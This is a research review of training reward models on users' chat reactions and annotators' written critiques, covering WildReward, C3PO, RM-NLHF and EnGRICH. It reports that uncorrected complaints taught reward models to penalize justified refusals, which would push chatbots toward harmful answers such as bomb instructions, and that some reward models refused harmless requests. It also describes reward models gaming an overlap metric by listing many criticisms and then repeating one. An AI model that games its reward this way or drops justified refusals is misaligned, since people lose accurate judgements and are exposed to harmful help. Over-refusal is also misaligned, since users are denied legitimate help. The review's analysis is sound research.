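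Tang and colleagues tested the satisfaction scores indirectly, without checking them against what real users thought. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote feedback on failed or blocked attempts during training, and the system converted it into rewards. Success rates then rose in four of five types of task and stayed the same in mathematics. The largest rise was in knowledge work, from 53% to 67%. However, Claude had instructions to explain the cause of each failure like an experienced coach. A grader that can use a careful explanation may still misjudge "ok thanks", which is the first example of user feedback in Tang and colleagues' prompt.

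### Silence, new topics and very short replies

Users who say nothing are the hardest to label. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried treating silence as criticism of BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot. They labelled a chatbot message good if the person replied and bad if the person left. This makes some sense for a chatbot meant for conversation, but a person who asks an assistant how to boil an egg may leave because the answer was all they needed.

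When Pang and colleagues used the label to choose among possible responses, the share of controversial ones rose from 17% to 24.5%, and people liked the responses no better than before. A user's reply can be a sign of annoyance. The researchers also tried counting the words in users' replies, but pointed out that a long reply might be a tirade.

Users' silence about an error doesn't mean they approve of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their logs with a collection of chats from 2019, where a sample of 100 conversations contained 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 pieces of feedback. Most of the errors must have passed without comment, so counting the lack of complaint as approval would have rewarded many of them.

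The table compares how four of these methods would treat the same reactions. It uses the simple "did they reply?" label for Pang and colleagues and the prompt's instructions for Chen and colleagues, though the model didn't always follow those instructions.

| User's reaction | Pang and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Bad | No feedback | No label | Cautious guess from the last exchange |
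| Starts a new topic | Good | No feedback | Positive | +0.3 |
| Writes "thanks" | Good | Positive | Positive | +1.0 |
| Writes "no, do X instead" | Good | Negative | Negative | −0.3 |

The methods agree only about thanks. They treat a new topic as anything from no feedback to clear approval, and Chen and colleagues themselves name switching to another task as a possible sign that the model has failed. Approval and failure are both plausible readings. After a correct answer about train times, a question about hotels suggests that the user has moved on to planning the next part of the trip. After three failed attempts to fix a spreadsheet, the same question suggests that the user has given up on the spreadsheet. The classifier therefore has to assess the earlier answers to interpret the new topic, although the user's reaction was supposed to provide that assessment.

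Very short replies are similarly hard to label. One user in Saito and colleagues' data asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied to the result with only "SHORTER". Another had asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then wrote "5 more". Both had marked the previous answer as dissatisfying. The first user was at least asking for a specific change, but "5 more" could easily have come from someone enjoying the list. Pang and colleagues found that their sentiment classifiers struggled with very short messages, so they gave a positive label only to replies of at least five words, which excludes clear praise such as "Perfect, thanks" along with the ambiguous replies.

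Rude words are an unreliable sign of hostility towards an assistant. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched about 1.5 million user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M for signs of hostility. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked a sample of the matches. Only 11.5% of the matches for profanity and 30% of those for insults were hostility aimed at the assistant. The other matches included fiction, role-play, quotations and text for translation. These figures measure hostility rather than dissatisfaction, so they would exclude a complaint such as "this damn code still won't run".

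Some of the hostility couldn't have been feedback, because it came in the user's first message. An independent moderation tool flagged harassment in 0.2% to 7% of first messages, depending on the model, a much wider range than in messages sent after an answer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that some models mostly attract more hostile users. A developer who treated hostile language as a negative reward would partly be measuring how hostile a model's users are.

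Sarcasm can cause the opposite error, where criticism is labelled as praise. Under Chen and colleagues' prompt, the "Great" in "Great, now the whole table is gone" would probably be treated much like "good". Neither that prompt nor the ones from Don-Yehiya and Tang and their colleagues mention sarcasm. A language model wrote the sarcastic remarks in Kongsilp's test, and nobody seems to have measured how often real users are sarcastic to an assistant. Praise is so rare in chat logs that even a few sarcastic remarks could make up a noticeable share of the positive labels. For example, if 1% of reactions are sincere praise and another 0.2% are sarcasm mislabelled as praise, one in six positive labels is a complaint.

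## When does a correctly understood remark still give the wrong reward?

A classifier that caught every sarcastic remark would still produce some wrong rewards. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, the chatbot refuses, and the user writes "This is useless." The classifier would be correct to label the remark negative, but the remark is only evidence that the user didn't get the instructions. If the label becomes a low reward for the refusal, training will push the chatbot towards explaining how to make bombs.

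Better reading comprehension won't fix this kind of error, because the program also has to consider things that aren't in the remark. The table gives three examples.

| Situation and remark | What the remark shows | Mistaken lesson |
|---|---|---|
| "This is useless", after a justified refusal | The user wanted the forbidden answer | Refusing is bad |
| "It should be vegan", after a pasta recipe | This user wants a vegan recipe | Everyone who asks for pasta wants it vegan |
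| "No emojis", about an email to the user's boss | Emails to the boss should have no emojis | Nothing should have emojis |

The evidence on refusals and personal wishes comes mainly from real reactions to chatbots, but the main experiment on remarks applied too widely used feedback that researchers and GPT-4 wrote for it.

### Complaints about justified refusals

Peng and colleagues ran into the first problem while building WildReward, a reward model that learns from users' reactions in WildChat. In their first sample of follow-up messages, gpt-oss-120b labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read 200 messages from the sample and found that most of the positive and negative labels were right. However, some of the negative messages were complaints about correct refusals.

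To make the training data, they had gpt-oss-120b sort reactions into five levels.

| Level | Example in the prompt | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

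The classifier's instructions are to rely on the user's latest message. But if the message is unclear, the classifier may look at the chatbot's answer and choose "positive engagement" for a good one or "explicit rejection" for a poor one. A label chosen this way reflects gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the answer, which may differ from the user's.

Peng and colleagues also relabelled about 12,310 neutral messages as positive because the same user had given praise within two turns, in a message on a similar subject. They checked 20 of these cases, and 90% supported the change. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

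They trained the reward model with ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For an answer x with label y, the model estimates the probability that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one example is

−Σ [t_k · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − t_k) · log(1 − P(y > k | x))], for k = 1, 2, 3,

where t_k is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. A label of 1 pushes all three probabilities down, while a label of 2 pushes the first one up and the other two down. The answer's score is

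R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x),

which is the average label the model expects. If it expects a label of 1 with 70% probability, 2 with 20% and 4 with 10%, the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 1.5.

The score predicts how the user will react. Someone who wanted bomb-making instructions will probably react badly to a refusal, so the most accurate score for that refusal is near 1. Collecting more reactions of the same kind would make the prediction more accurate without making it a better reward.

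So Peng and colleagues added a check. For every reaction in the two negative levels, they gave gpt-oss-120b the original request and the chatbot's response, but not the complaint. The model classified whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. The check corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. The researchers don't state which label the justified refusals got instead.

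To measure the effect, they trained versions of the smaller WildReward model without the check and tested them on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), where a reward model must choose the better of two responses. One part of its safety test has 284 harmful requests, such as "How to make a bomb?", where the right choice is a refusal and the wrong one is a harmful answer from an uncensored model. The other part has 157 requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. There the right choice is a helpful answer, and the wrong one is a refusal from GPT-4o instructed to be over-cautious.

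| Version of WildReward | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the relabelled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Removing the check lowered accuracy on harmful requests by 62 points and raised accuracy on harmless ones by 25, and both changes have the same cause. Every pair contains one refusal and one answer, so a reward model that always scored the refusal lower would get 0% on the harmful requests and 100% on the harmless ones. The model trained on uncorrected complaints came fairly close to this, scoring the refusal higher for 28.5% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. A good deal of its 97% accuracy on harmless requests therefore probably came from scoring refusals lower in general, not from recognizing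 that the requests were harmless.

With the check, the model scored the refusal higher for 90.4% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of request rose from 62.8% to 81.2%. But it now gives some needless refusals the higher score, so a chatbot trained on those scores might turn away people asking about video games.

One likely reason 572 labels could have such a large effect is that refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues, who studied feedback in the same kind of chat logs, found that refusals made up less than 1% of responses in WildChat. At that rate, WildReward's training data would contain fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the check would have changed the labels of at least 30% of them. The check changed the model's accuracy on chat, mathematics and code by no more than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at those tasks would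 have had no reason to suspect the labels.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. Leaving out the relabelled neutral messages, which have no obvious connection with refusals, also cut accuracy on harmful requests by 22 points. Leaving out both the messages and the check reduced that accuracy less than leaving out the check alone. Peng and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 62 points, though.

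### Praise for the wrong thing

Positive remarks can mislead in the same way, because some users thank a chatbot for an answer it shouldn't have given. Liu and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of prompts whose answers drew positive reactions, prompts whose answers drew negative reactions and prompts chosen at random. They took 1,000 of each kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another 1,000 of each from WildChat. In both collections, the prompts whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of the conversations and found users praising the model for not refusing unsuitable requests.

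The measured difference was small, but the true difference may be larger, because Liu and colleagues found the reactions with an automatic classifier whose positive labels were often wrong, and such errors make the groups look more alike. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users also praised a model to encourage it to go further with a harmful task, so their praise isn't even good evidence that they liked the answer.

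This does not make complaints in general suspect, since most are about something other than a refusal. Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise or in random samples, and made up under 3% of responses in each group. But the few complaints about refusals can supply much of what a reward model learns about refusing.

Filtering helped much less in a system at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages people would mark with a heart emoji, so their evidence is about wordless reactions. The model sometimes penalized valid refusals. The researchers tried to remove the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. Perhaps people so seldom give a heart to any refusal that the remaining examples still taught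 the model to score refusals low.

Han and colleagues relied instead on a separate reward for safety. In the final training, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts either 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Both versions still scored lower on safety than a model trained without predicted hearts. A second reward can limit the damage from the first, but the two still conflict.

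A complaint about a justified refusal may also be partly right. Suppose someone asks how to pick the lock of a flat and the chatbot replies only that it can't help. Refusing to teach lock-picking may be defensible, but the chatbot could have suggested calling a locksmith or the landlord. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that rewards such indirect help and penalizes unsafe content according to its severity. WildReward's check only sorts refusals into justified and unjustified ones, so a curt refusal and a helpful one pass equally well.

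### Complaints that apply to one person

The vegan pasta example comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They needed real complaints for an experiment on revising answers, and noticed that many expressed one user's preferences. The recipe may have been excellent for people who eat cheese, but the user's reply added a requirement that the original request hadn't mentioned.

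They therefore had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each complaint should apply to all future users who ask the same question. They prompted it to accept complaints about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information, and to reject matters of taste, such as "Make it shorter", and needs specific to one user. Gemini accepted 47.9% of the complaints, so more than half would be doubtful evidence of what makes a good answer for other people.

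A human annotator reviewed 165 of Gemini's verdicts and marked 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but didn't know enough about the subject to judge the other 6.7%. Excluding those, 92% were correct. That figure may be slightly too high, because the annotator saw Gemini's verdict and reasons before deciding. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also don't report whether the mistakes were mostly personal wishes that Gemini accepted or real faults that it rejected. If acceptances and rejections were wrong equally often, about 37 of the 479 complaints accepted from every 1,000 would be personal, down from roughly 500 in the unfiltered set.

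Peng and colleagues found far fewer complaints of this kind. They started with a test set of about 1,000 reactions, split roughly evenly between praise and complaints. Two of the researchers marked complaints that reflected personal preference, and any complaint marked by either was removed. This left 948 reactions, so they probably removed about a tenth of the complaints. Their classifier accepted only explicit criticism, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues also count rephrased requests and requests for clarification as complaints. People often use these to add something they forgot to mention, which could explain much of the difference.

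Personal wishes would matter less if they cancelled out, but the people whose wishes the answer already meets seldom write anything. Suppose 5% of people who ask for a pasta recipe want a vegan one and the rest prefer the ordinary one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the vegan recipe should score

ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.9

relative to the ordinary recipe. But the 5% write back to ask for a change, while most of the 95% go and cook. If a developer turns each request into a preference pair with the vegan recipe as the winner, every pair points the same way. Training will then raise the vegan recipe's score above the other one, and will keep widening the gap for as long as it continues. The reward model ends up recommending vegan pasta to everyone, even though every remark was sincere and the program understood them all.

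Even among people who write comments, a few can supply much of the feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) looked at doctors' comments on software that writes up their consultations. Of 470 physicians, 415 submitted no comments, while the most active submitted 151. When the researchers grouped the comments by subject, one group was about sleep medicine, apparently because a single sleep specialist had written so many. They point out that this group doesn't show the software is especially bad at sleep medicine.

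Collecting the data from more people seems to help. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the models trained on more users consistently did better. The larger group probably also asked a wider range of questions, so the improvement may not come only from averaging out individual tastes. More users also wouldn't solve the pasta problem if the satisfied ones stayed silent.

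A filter that looks at one remark at a time also rejects "Make it shorter" as a matter of taste. But if most people who ask a certain question want a shorter answer, the answer is too long, and the developer can learn this only by comparing many users' reactions to similar answers. Rejected remarks can also be useful for personalization, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recognize, since the user who wanted vegan pasta may well want vegan soup.

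### Remarks applied too widely

Even when a system serves only one person, it can be unclear how widely a request applies, such as whether the vegan request covers soup. Some methods turn a complaint into a rule. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) gives an example in which a user complains that a news report about an academic paper is too technical, and a language model turns the complaint into the rule "Use accessible, non-technical news style". The method then revises the report and trains on the original and the revision as a preference pair. The rule is a fair reading of the complaint, but it leaves out that the user was asking for a news report, and the same person might want every technical detail in a literature review.

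Stephan and colleagues designed their method, C3PO, to control how far a remark spreads. It starts with one sentence of feedback, such as the request for code-only answers to Python questions, and creates its own training data:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts in which the feedback might matter, such as data structures in various languages.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies and others that only look related. The method also takes unrelated prompts from an existing dataset, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"
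3. The model that will receive the training, Mistral 7B, answers all of these prompts in its usual way.
4. Where the feedback applies, Mistral revises its answer to follow it. The revision and the original form a preference pair, with the revision as the winner.

Training then minimizes

L = L_DPO(applies) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(looks related),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly to protect the model's existing behaviour. The first term uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a revision y⁺ and an original answer y⁻, it is

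−log σ(log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]),

where π₀ is the model before training and π the model during training. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with an answer's score given by how much training has raised its probability. The other two terms are −log π(y) for Mistral's original answers, so they are smallest when the model keeps answering as it did before. The loss changes the model on one set of prompts and holds it in place on the other two.

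Stephan and colleagues tested this with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. They compared each new answer with Mistral's original one, giving 1 if it followed the feedback much better and −1 if it followed it much worse. Simple rules scored the answers for 14 pieces of feedback, and GPT-4 scored the rest. For prompts the feedback didn't apply to, they ignored the score's sign and measured only how much the behaviour had changed.

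| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Train on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the preference pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

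C3PO kept most of the improvement and removed most of the overgeneralization. Stephan and colleagues describe that reduction as 30%, but a fall from 0.503 to 0.150 is a reduction of 70%, or 0.353 on their scale. DPO alone, trained on the same pairs that C3PO used, changed the model more where the feedback didn't apply than where it did. Those pairs show how to apply the feedback but include no examples of when not to apply it.

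However, the test can't detect mistakes GPT-4 made in deciding which prompts the feedback covered. The researchers set aside a fifth of the prompts in each category for testing, so any such mistake would appear in both the training and the test prompts, and C3PO would score well for reproducing it. The feedback was also unusually clear about when it applied. Stephan and colleagues wanted feedback that applied only in some contexts, and their examples name the context, as in "when drafting emails to my boss". If a user wrote only "too long", GPT-4 would have to guess which prompts the user meant.

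### Knowing when a preference applies

More recent work studies assistants that store a user's preferences and reuse them in later conversations. These studies supply the preferences directly, so they don't test whether a program can extract them from a critique. In *BenchPreS* (2026), the models that most reliably applied preferences where they belonged also applied them most often where they didn't. Prompting the models to be selective, or letting them reason, helped only partly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls over-personalization a central challenge, and its tests include outdated preferences and ones the user has explicitly removed.

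The models can often identify when a preference doesn't apply. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026), Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS when asked only whether each one suited the situation. But when it was asked to write the response, an LLM judge rated how strongly the unsuitable preferences showed at 9.44 out of 10.

Asking for a decision and a response in the same prompt gave mixed results. Gemma's rating for unsuitable preferences fell to 1.83, but it also rejected more of the suitable ones, much as Mistral had when Stephan and colleagues told it to reason first. Ministral 3 8B, a smaller model, rejected only 19% of the unsuitable preferences, down from 84% when deciding was its only task.

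To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned towards applying a preference, using

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

Just mentioning in the prompt that the model would have to write an answer afterwards raised s. The model could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, but it was more inclined to apply both. Subtracting a constant from s reduced the use of unsuitable preferences and kept most of the use of suitable ones. A developer without access to the model's probabilities could try the simpler precaution of asking about each preference in a separate call and passing on only those that apply.

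A correction can also reach too few cases. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) studies direct edits to a model's knowledge of images and text, which differ considerably from user feedback. Among edits that worked on the original question, 62.2% spread to the right range of other questions, 28.6% to too few and 7.2% to too many. If a chatbot's correction spread to too few questions, a user who corrected the date of a battle could get the wrong date again after rewording the question. C3PO's measure of unwanted change would count that as a success, because no answers to other questions had changed.

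## How well can annotators' written reasons supervise a reward model?

Paid annotators' written reasons avoid some of the problems with chat users' remarks. Annotators judge answers to other people's questions under written guidelines, so they have little reason to make new requests or complain about a refusal. They also often choose between two answers before explaining their choice, so a program that reads the explanation mainly has to identify the reasons for the preference.

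Programs still make mistakes when they read people's written reasons as a reward signal, and a few researchers have tried to measure how often. Nearly all of their evidence concerns people's critiques of AI outputs. The exception is an experiment with simulated robots, in which the researchers supplied the reasons.

### Where the critiques come from

Most of this work uses critiques that NVIDIA collected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the main dataset, for which more than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of answers from 17 language models. Three to five annotators saw each pair. They rated how much better one answer was than the other, or marked neither as valid, and justified the rating in 10 to 50 words. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators were not allowed to use language models. The finished dataset has 40,476 pairs.

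The ratings agree closely, with a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones. This is partly because the researchers kept only the three closest ratings of each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. The kappa covers only the ratings, so it doesn't show whether annotators who preferred the same answer had the same reason.

The researchers also removed unsafe prompts and answers. Training on these critiques is therefore unlikely to make a reward model penalize justified refusals, but it also won't teach the model when a refusal is justified.

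### Right choices with bad reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers usually train it with a reward of 1 if its pick matches the annotators' and 0 if it doesn't. With only two answers to choose from, the model can match the annotators by luck after writing a bad critique, and training then encourages that critique. The same kind of reward works well in mathematics, where bad working seldom leads to the right answer.

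Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, a different team from NVIDIA's, measured how often models pick the correct response but give a flawed critique, then proposed a remedy called RM-NLHF. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, this happened in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those by RM-R1 7B, a small open reward model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a critique flawed if its main points overlapped too little with the annotators' points, so a different but equally good reason would have counted as flawed. When the researchers checked 49 of these judgments, 45 were correct. If Gemini misjudges sound and flawed critiques equally often, the true figures are nearer 21%, 30% and 43%. That wouldn't change the ranking or make the problem rare, though Gemini was also judging its own critiques, which may have made its result look better.

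### A bonus for the right reason

RM-NLHF's bonus for making the annotators' points depends on how far the two critiques overlap.

| Reward model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unusable format | −1 |
| Wrong pick | 0 |
| Right pick, overlap of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right pick, overlap above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Wrong picks never get the bonus, because they almost always came with flawed critiques.

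GPT-5 mini measures the overlap by identifying the key arguments in both critiques, which its prompt defines as reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. Two arguments match only if they mean the same thing and take the same stance on the same answer. GPT-5 mini therefore has to get polarity and target right, and it can misread mixed verdicts just as any other reader can. Comparisons are also hard to match. "Answer A is more accurate" and "answer B gets the dates wrong" may express the same reason, but they don't match under a strict reading of the rule because they are about different answers.

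The overlap is an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's arguments that match one of the annotators', and R is the share of the annotators' arguments that the model found. If the annotators identified a fatal error, the prompt says to count only that error on their side. Suppose the reward model finds the error and adds two other strong arguments. P is 1/3 and R is 1, so F1 is exactly 0.5 and the model gets no bonus. With only one extra argument, F1 is 0.67 and it does. The extra arguments may be perfectly true, but an annotator with a limit of 50 words had little room for them.

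Wang and colleagues penalized extra arguments because, when they rewarded R alone, the reward model learned to list many criticisms so that some would match. Rewarding F1 stopped this, but after long training the model began repeating the same criticism, and its picks got worse. They then told GPT-5 mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

### What 49 critiques can show

To test the reading step, Wang and colleagues labelled by hand whether a reward model's critique of each of 49 HelpSteer3 pairs was correct. They compared these labels with the verdicts of three language models. Each model judged every critique twice, once without seeing the annotators' critiques and once by its overlap with them. The table shows how many verdicts matched the hand labels.

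| Model doing the reading | No human critique | Overlap of all points | Overlap of key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 42 (86%) | 45 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 (49%) | 38 (78%) | 42 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 (27%) | 37 (76%) | 36 (73%) |

The annotators' critiques helped GPT-5 mini. It was right about half the time without them and in 42 of the 49 cases with them.

The sample is too small to estimate accuracy precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 73% to 93% for GPT-5 mini, which reads the critiques during training, 81% to 97% for Gemini, and 60% to 84% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini and GPT-5 mini differ by only three critiques, so the test can't show which reads better. GPT-5 mini's seven mistakes are also far too few to show whether it has particular trouble with negation or comparisons.

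Wang and colleagues also don't state how many of the 49 critiques were sound, so it's unclear what score a program could get without reading them. When GPT-4o mini judged the critiques directly, it got only 13 right, much worse than chance, most likely because it approved nearly all of them when most were flawed. If it approved every one, only 13 were sound, and a program that rejected everything would have scored 36. That is the same score GPT-4o mini got by comparing key points, and only six below GPT-5 mini's 42.

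A misread critique costs the reward model only the bonus, which sounds minor. But RM-NLHF trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at the same question. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts all make the right pick with sound critiques, and GPT-5 mini misreads one of them. That attempt ends up with

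(1 − (1 + 7λ/8)) / (λ√7/8) = −√7,

or about −2.6, whatever the value of λ. Shrinking the bonus gives no protection when nothing else in the group varies.

### Pairs that have no human critique

Only 36,255 of RM-NLHF's 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, a model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the question, the two answers and the reward model's critique. MetaRM is trained on the pairs with human critiques to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the reward based on GPT-5 mini's reading. Any systematic mistakes in GPT-5 mini's readings are therefore likely to carry over to the pairs without human critiques.

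The researchers keep training MetaRM alongside the reward model because a version they froze at the start became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. They measured that accuracy against Gemini's comparisons, not people's judgements. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, without using MetaRM for the rest, did worse than giving no bonus.

The fairest way to measure what the human critiques added is to compare RM-NLHF with the same model trained on the same data without the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF averaged 63.4% and the version without the bonus averaged 61.6%. Wang and colleagues print 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but its seven scores average 63.4%. RM-NLHF also beat RM-R1 and RRM, two earlier reward models built from the same starting model, by 5.8 and 4.5 points, but their developers had trained them on different data.

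The gain looks larger in the models trained on these reward models' verdicts. With four language models as judges, a chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained without the human critiques and lost 39.4%. The bonus also led the reward model to use "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

### Splitting critiques into key points

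RM-NLHF uses a human critique only to check whether the overlap passed 0.5. EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, keeps more of the critique's detail. Qwen3.7-Max, a large language model, first turns each of 12,000 human critiques into a list of key points, each a specific claim about one of the answers. A smaller model, the rubric generator, is then trained to write such lists from the question and answers alone, so it can supply them for 48,000 pairs that have no human critiques. Another model, the verifier, compares the reward model's critique with the list and labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect.

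Suppose a key point is that answer B's multiplication is wrong. A critique that only calls B less detailed counts as missing the point, as does one that covers it only partially. A critique that says B multiplied correctly is labeled "incorrect". The labels distinguish omitting a point from contradicting it, which a plain overlap score doesn't do.

If m key points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

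Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three of four key points scores 6/7, or 0.86. If the verifier misses one of the three, the score falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If it reads that point as its opposite, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57. A reversal therefore lowers the score slightly more than an oversight does.

The reward for a right pick is 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, so the reversal lowers it from 1.43 to 1.29. EnGRICH subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small misreading isn't magnified. The formula also ignores arguments that aren't on the list, so a reward model that finds a fatal error and two other faults loses no reward for the other two.

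Li and colleagues trained two models with each method and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH without the Keypoint-F1 reward | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| EnGRICH with the rubric generator frozen | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat RM-NLHF by about three points with both models. RM-NLHF scored within 0.3 points of training on correct picks, although Wang and colleagues had found a gain of nearly two points. Li and colleagues' result suggests that this gain is fragile, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding, because they ran their own version of RM-NLHF with a third as many human critiques.

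When the rubric generator was frozen after learning from all 12,000 human critiques, nearly all of EnGRICH's advantage disappeared. This casts some doubt on the idea that the critiques produced most of that advantage. In the full version, the generator keeps learning during training. It gets a higher reward for rubrics that score correct picks above incorrect ones and, where human critiques exist, for rubrics that rank the reward model's critiques as the human key points do. Freezing the generator removes both signals, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

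Li and colleagues also tested the value of the critiques more directly. They kept all the preference labels and varied only the number of human critiques, from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Benchmark results improved as the number rose. The Keypoint-F1 reward also reduced the share of correct picks that had flawed critiques, from 34.2% to 28.1% for Qwen and from 25.8% to 17.1% for Gemma, with GPT-5.5 doing the comparison.

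It is unknown how accurately Qwen3.7-Max reads the human critiques. The instruction in *EnGRICH* to preserve polarity and qualifications applies only to the reward model's critiques, which GPT-5.5 splits for evaluation. The appendices don't include a prompt for splitting the human critiques or any check of the key points against human readers.

GPT-5.5 also checks the rubric generator's key points, but against the two answers instead of the annotators' words. This would catch some misreadings. If an annotator wrote "isn't wrong, just incomplete" and the generator had learned to produce "is wrong" for such answers, checking the answer itself could expose the error. But a key point that was true of the answers would pass even if the annotator cared about something else entirely. Li and colleagues recognize that Keypoint-F1 measures quality only relative to the list and the verifier's labels.

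### A check against human readers

NVIDIA's researchers checked a language model's reading of written criticism against people for *RLBFF*. The criticism came from a companion dataset, HelpSteer3-Feedback, in which up to three annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer. DeepSeek V3, an open language model, extracted yes-or-no judgements from these critiques, each on a principle such as clarity. It had to quote a supporting passage first, because in early trials without quotations it often invented principles. A text-matching program then removed the 2.2% of principles whose quotations didn't plausibly come from the critique.

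Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave three volunteers the same 126 critiques, each with one extracted principle and a yes-or-no answer for it, and asked whether the principle and answer were faithful to the critique. The majority judged both faithful in 88.9% of cases. The 95% confidence interval is 82% to 93%, narrower than the interval for GPT-5 mini's 42 out of 49.

The volunteers agreed more often than their kappa of 0.447 suggests. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. If 85% of the individual verdicts were favourable, for example, a kappa of 0.447 would mean that two volunteers agreed about 86% of the time.

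Each volunteer gave a single verdict on the principle and its yes or no together, so the result can't show whether DeepSeek mostly mistook the target or the polarity. Some principles contain a negation, such as "avoidance of repetition", where a "yes" means a fault is absent. These are an obvious place to look for reversed labels, but the check has no separate figure for them. It also didn't count the points DeepSeek left out.

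The researchers then applied a much stricter filter. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned a similar one. To match similar phrases, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", they used an embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers. This cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000. It probably removed many misreadings, since a program is unlikely to produce the same mistaken principle from several differently worded critiques. But it also removed anything that only one person noticed. If one annotator checked a date and found it wrong while the others praised the style, the filter would discard the remark about the date, which was the most useful one.

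The researchers deliberately preferred a few reliable labels to many doubtful ones. The remaining principles are quite general. There are only 1,414 distinct ones, and more than half are single words like "clarity", so a reward model can learn that an answer was unclear but not which paragraph was unclear. Even so, reward models trained on these judgements could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. They reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, another test of choosing the better of two answers.

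### Taking only the target from the words

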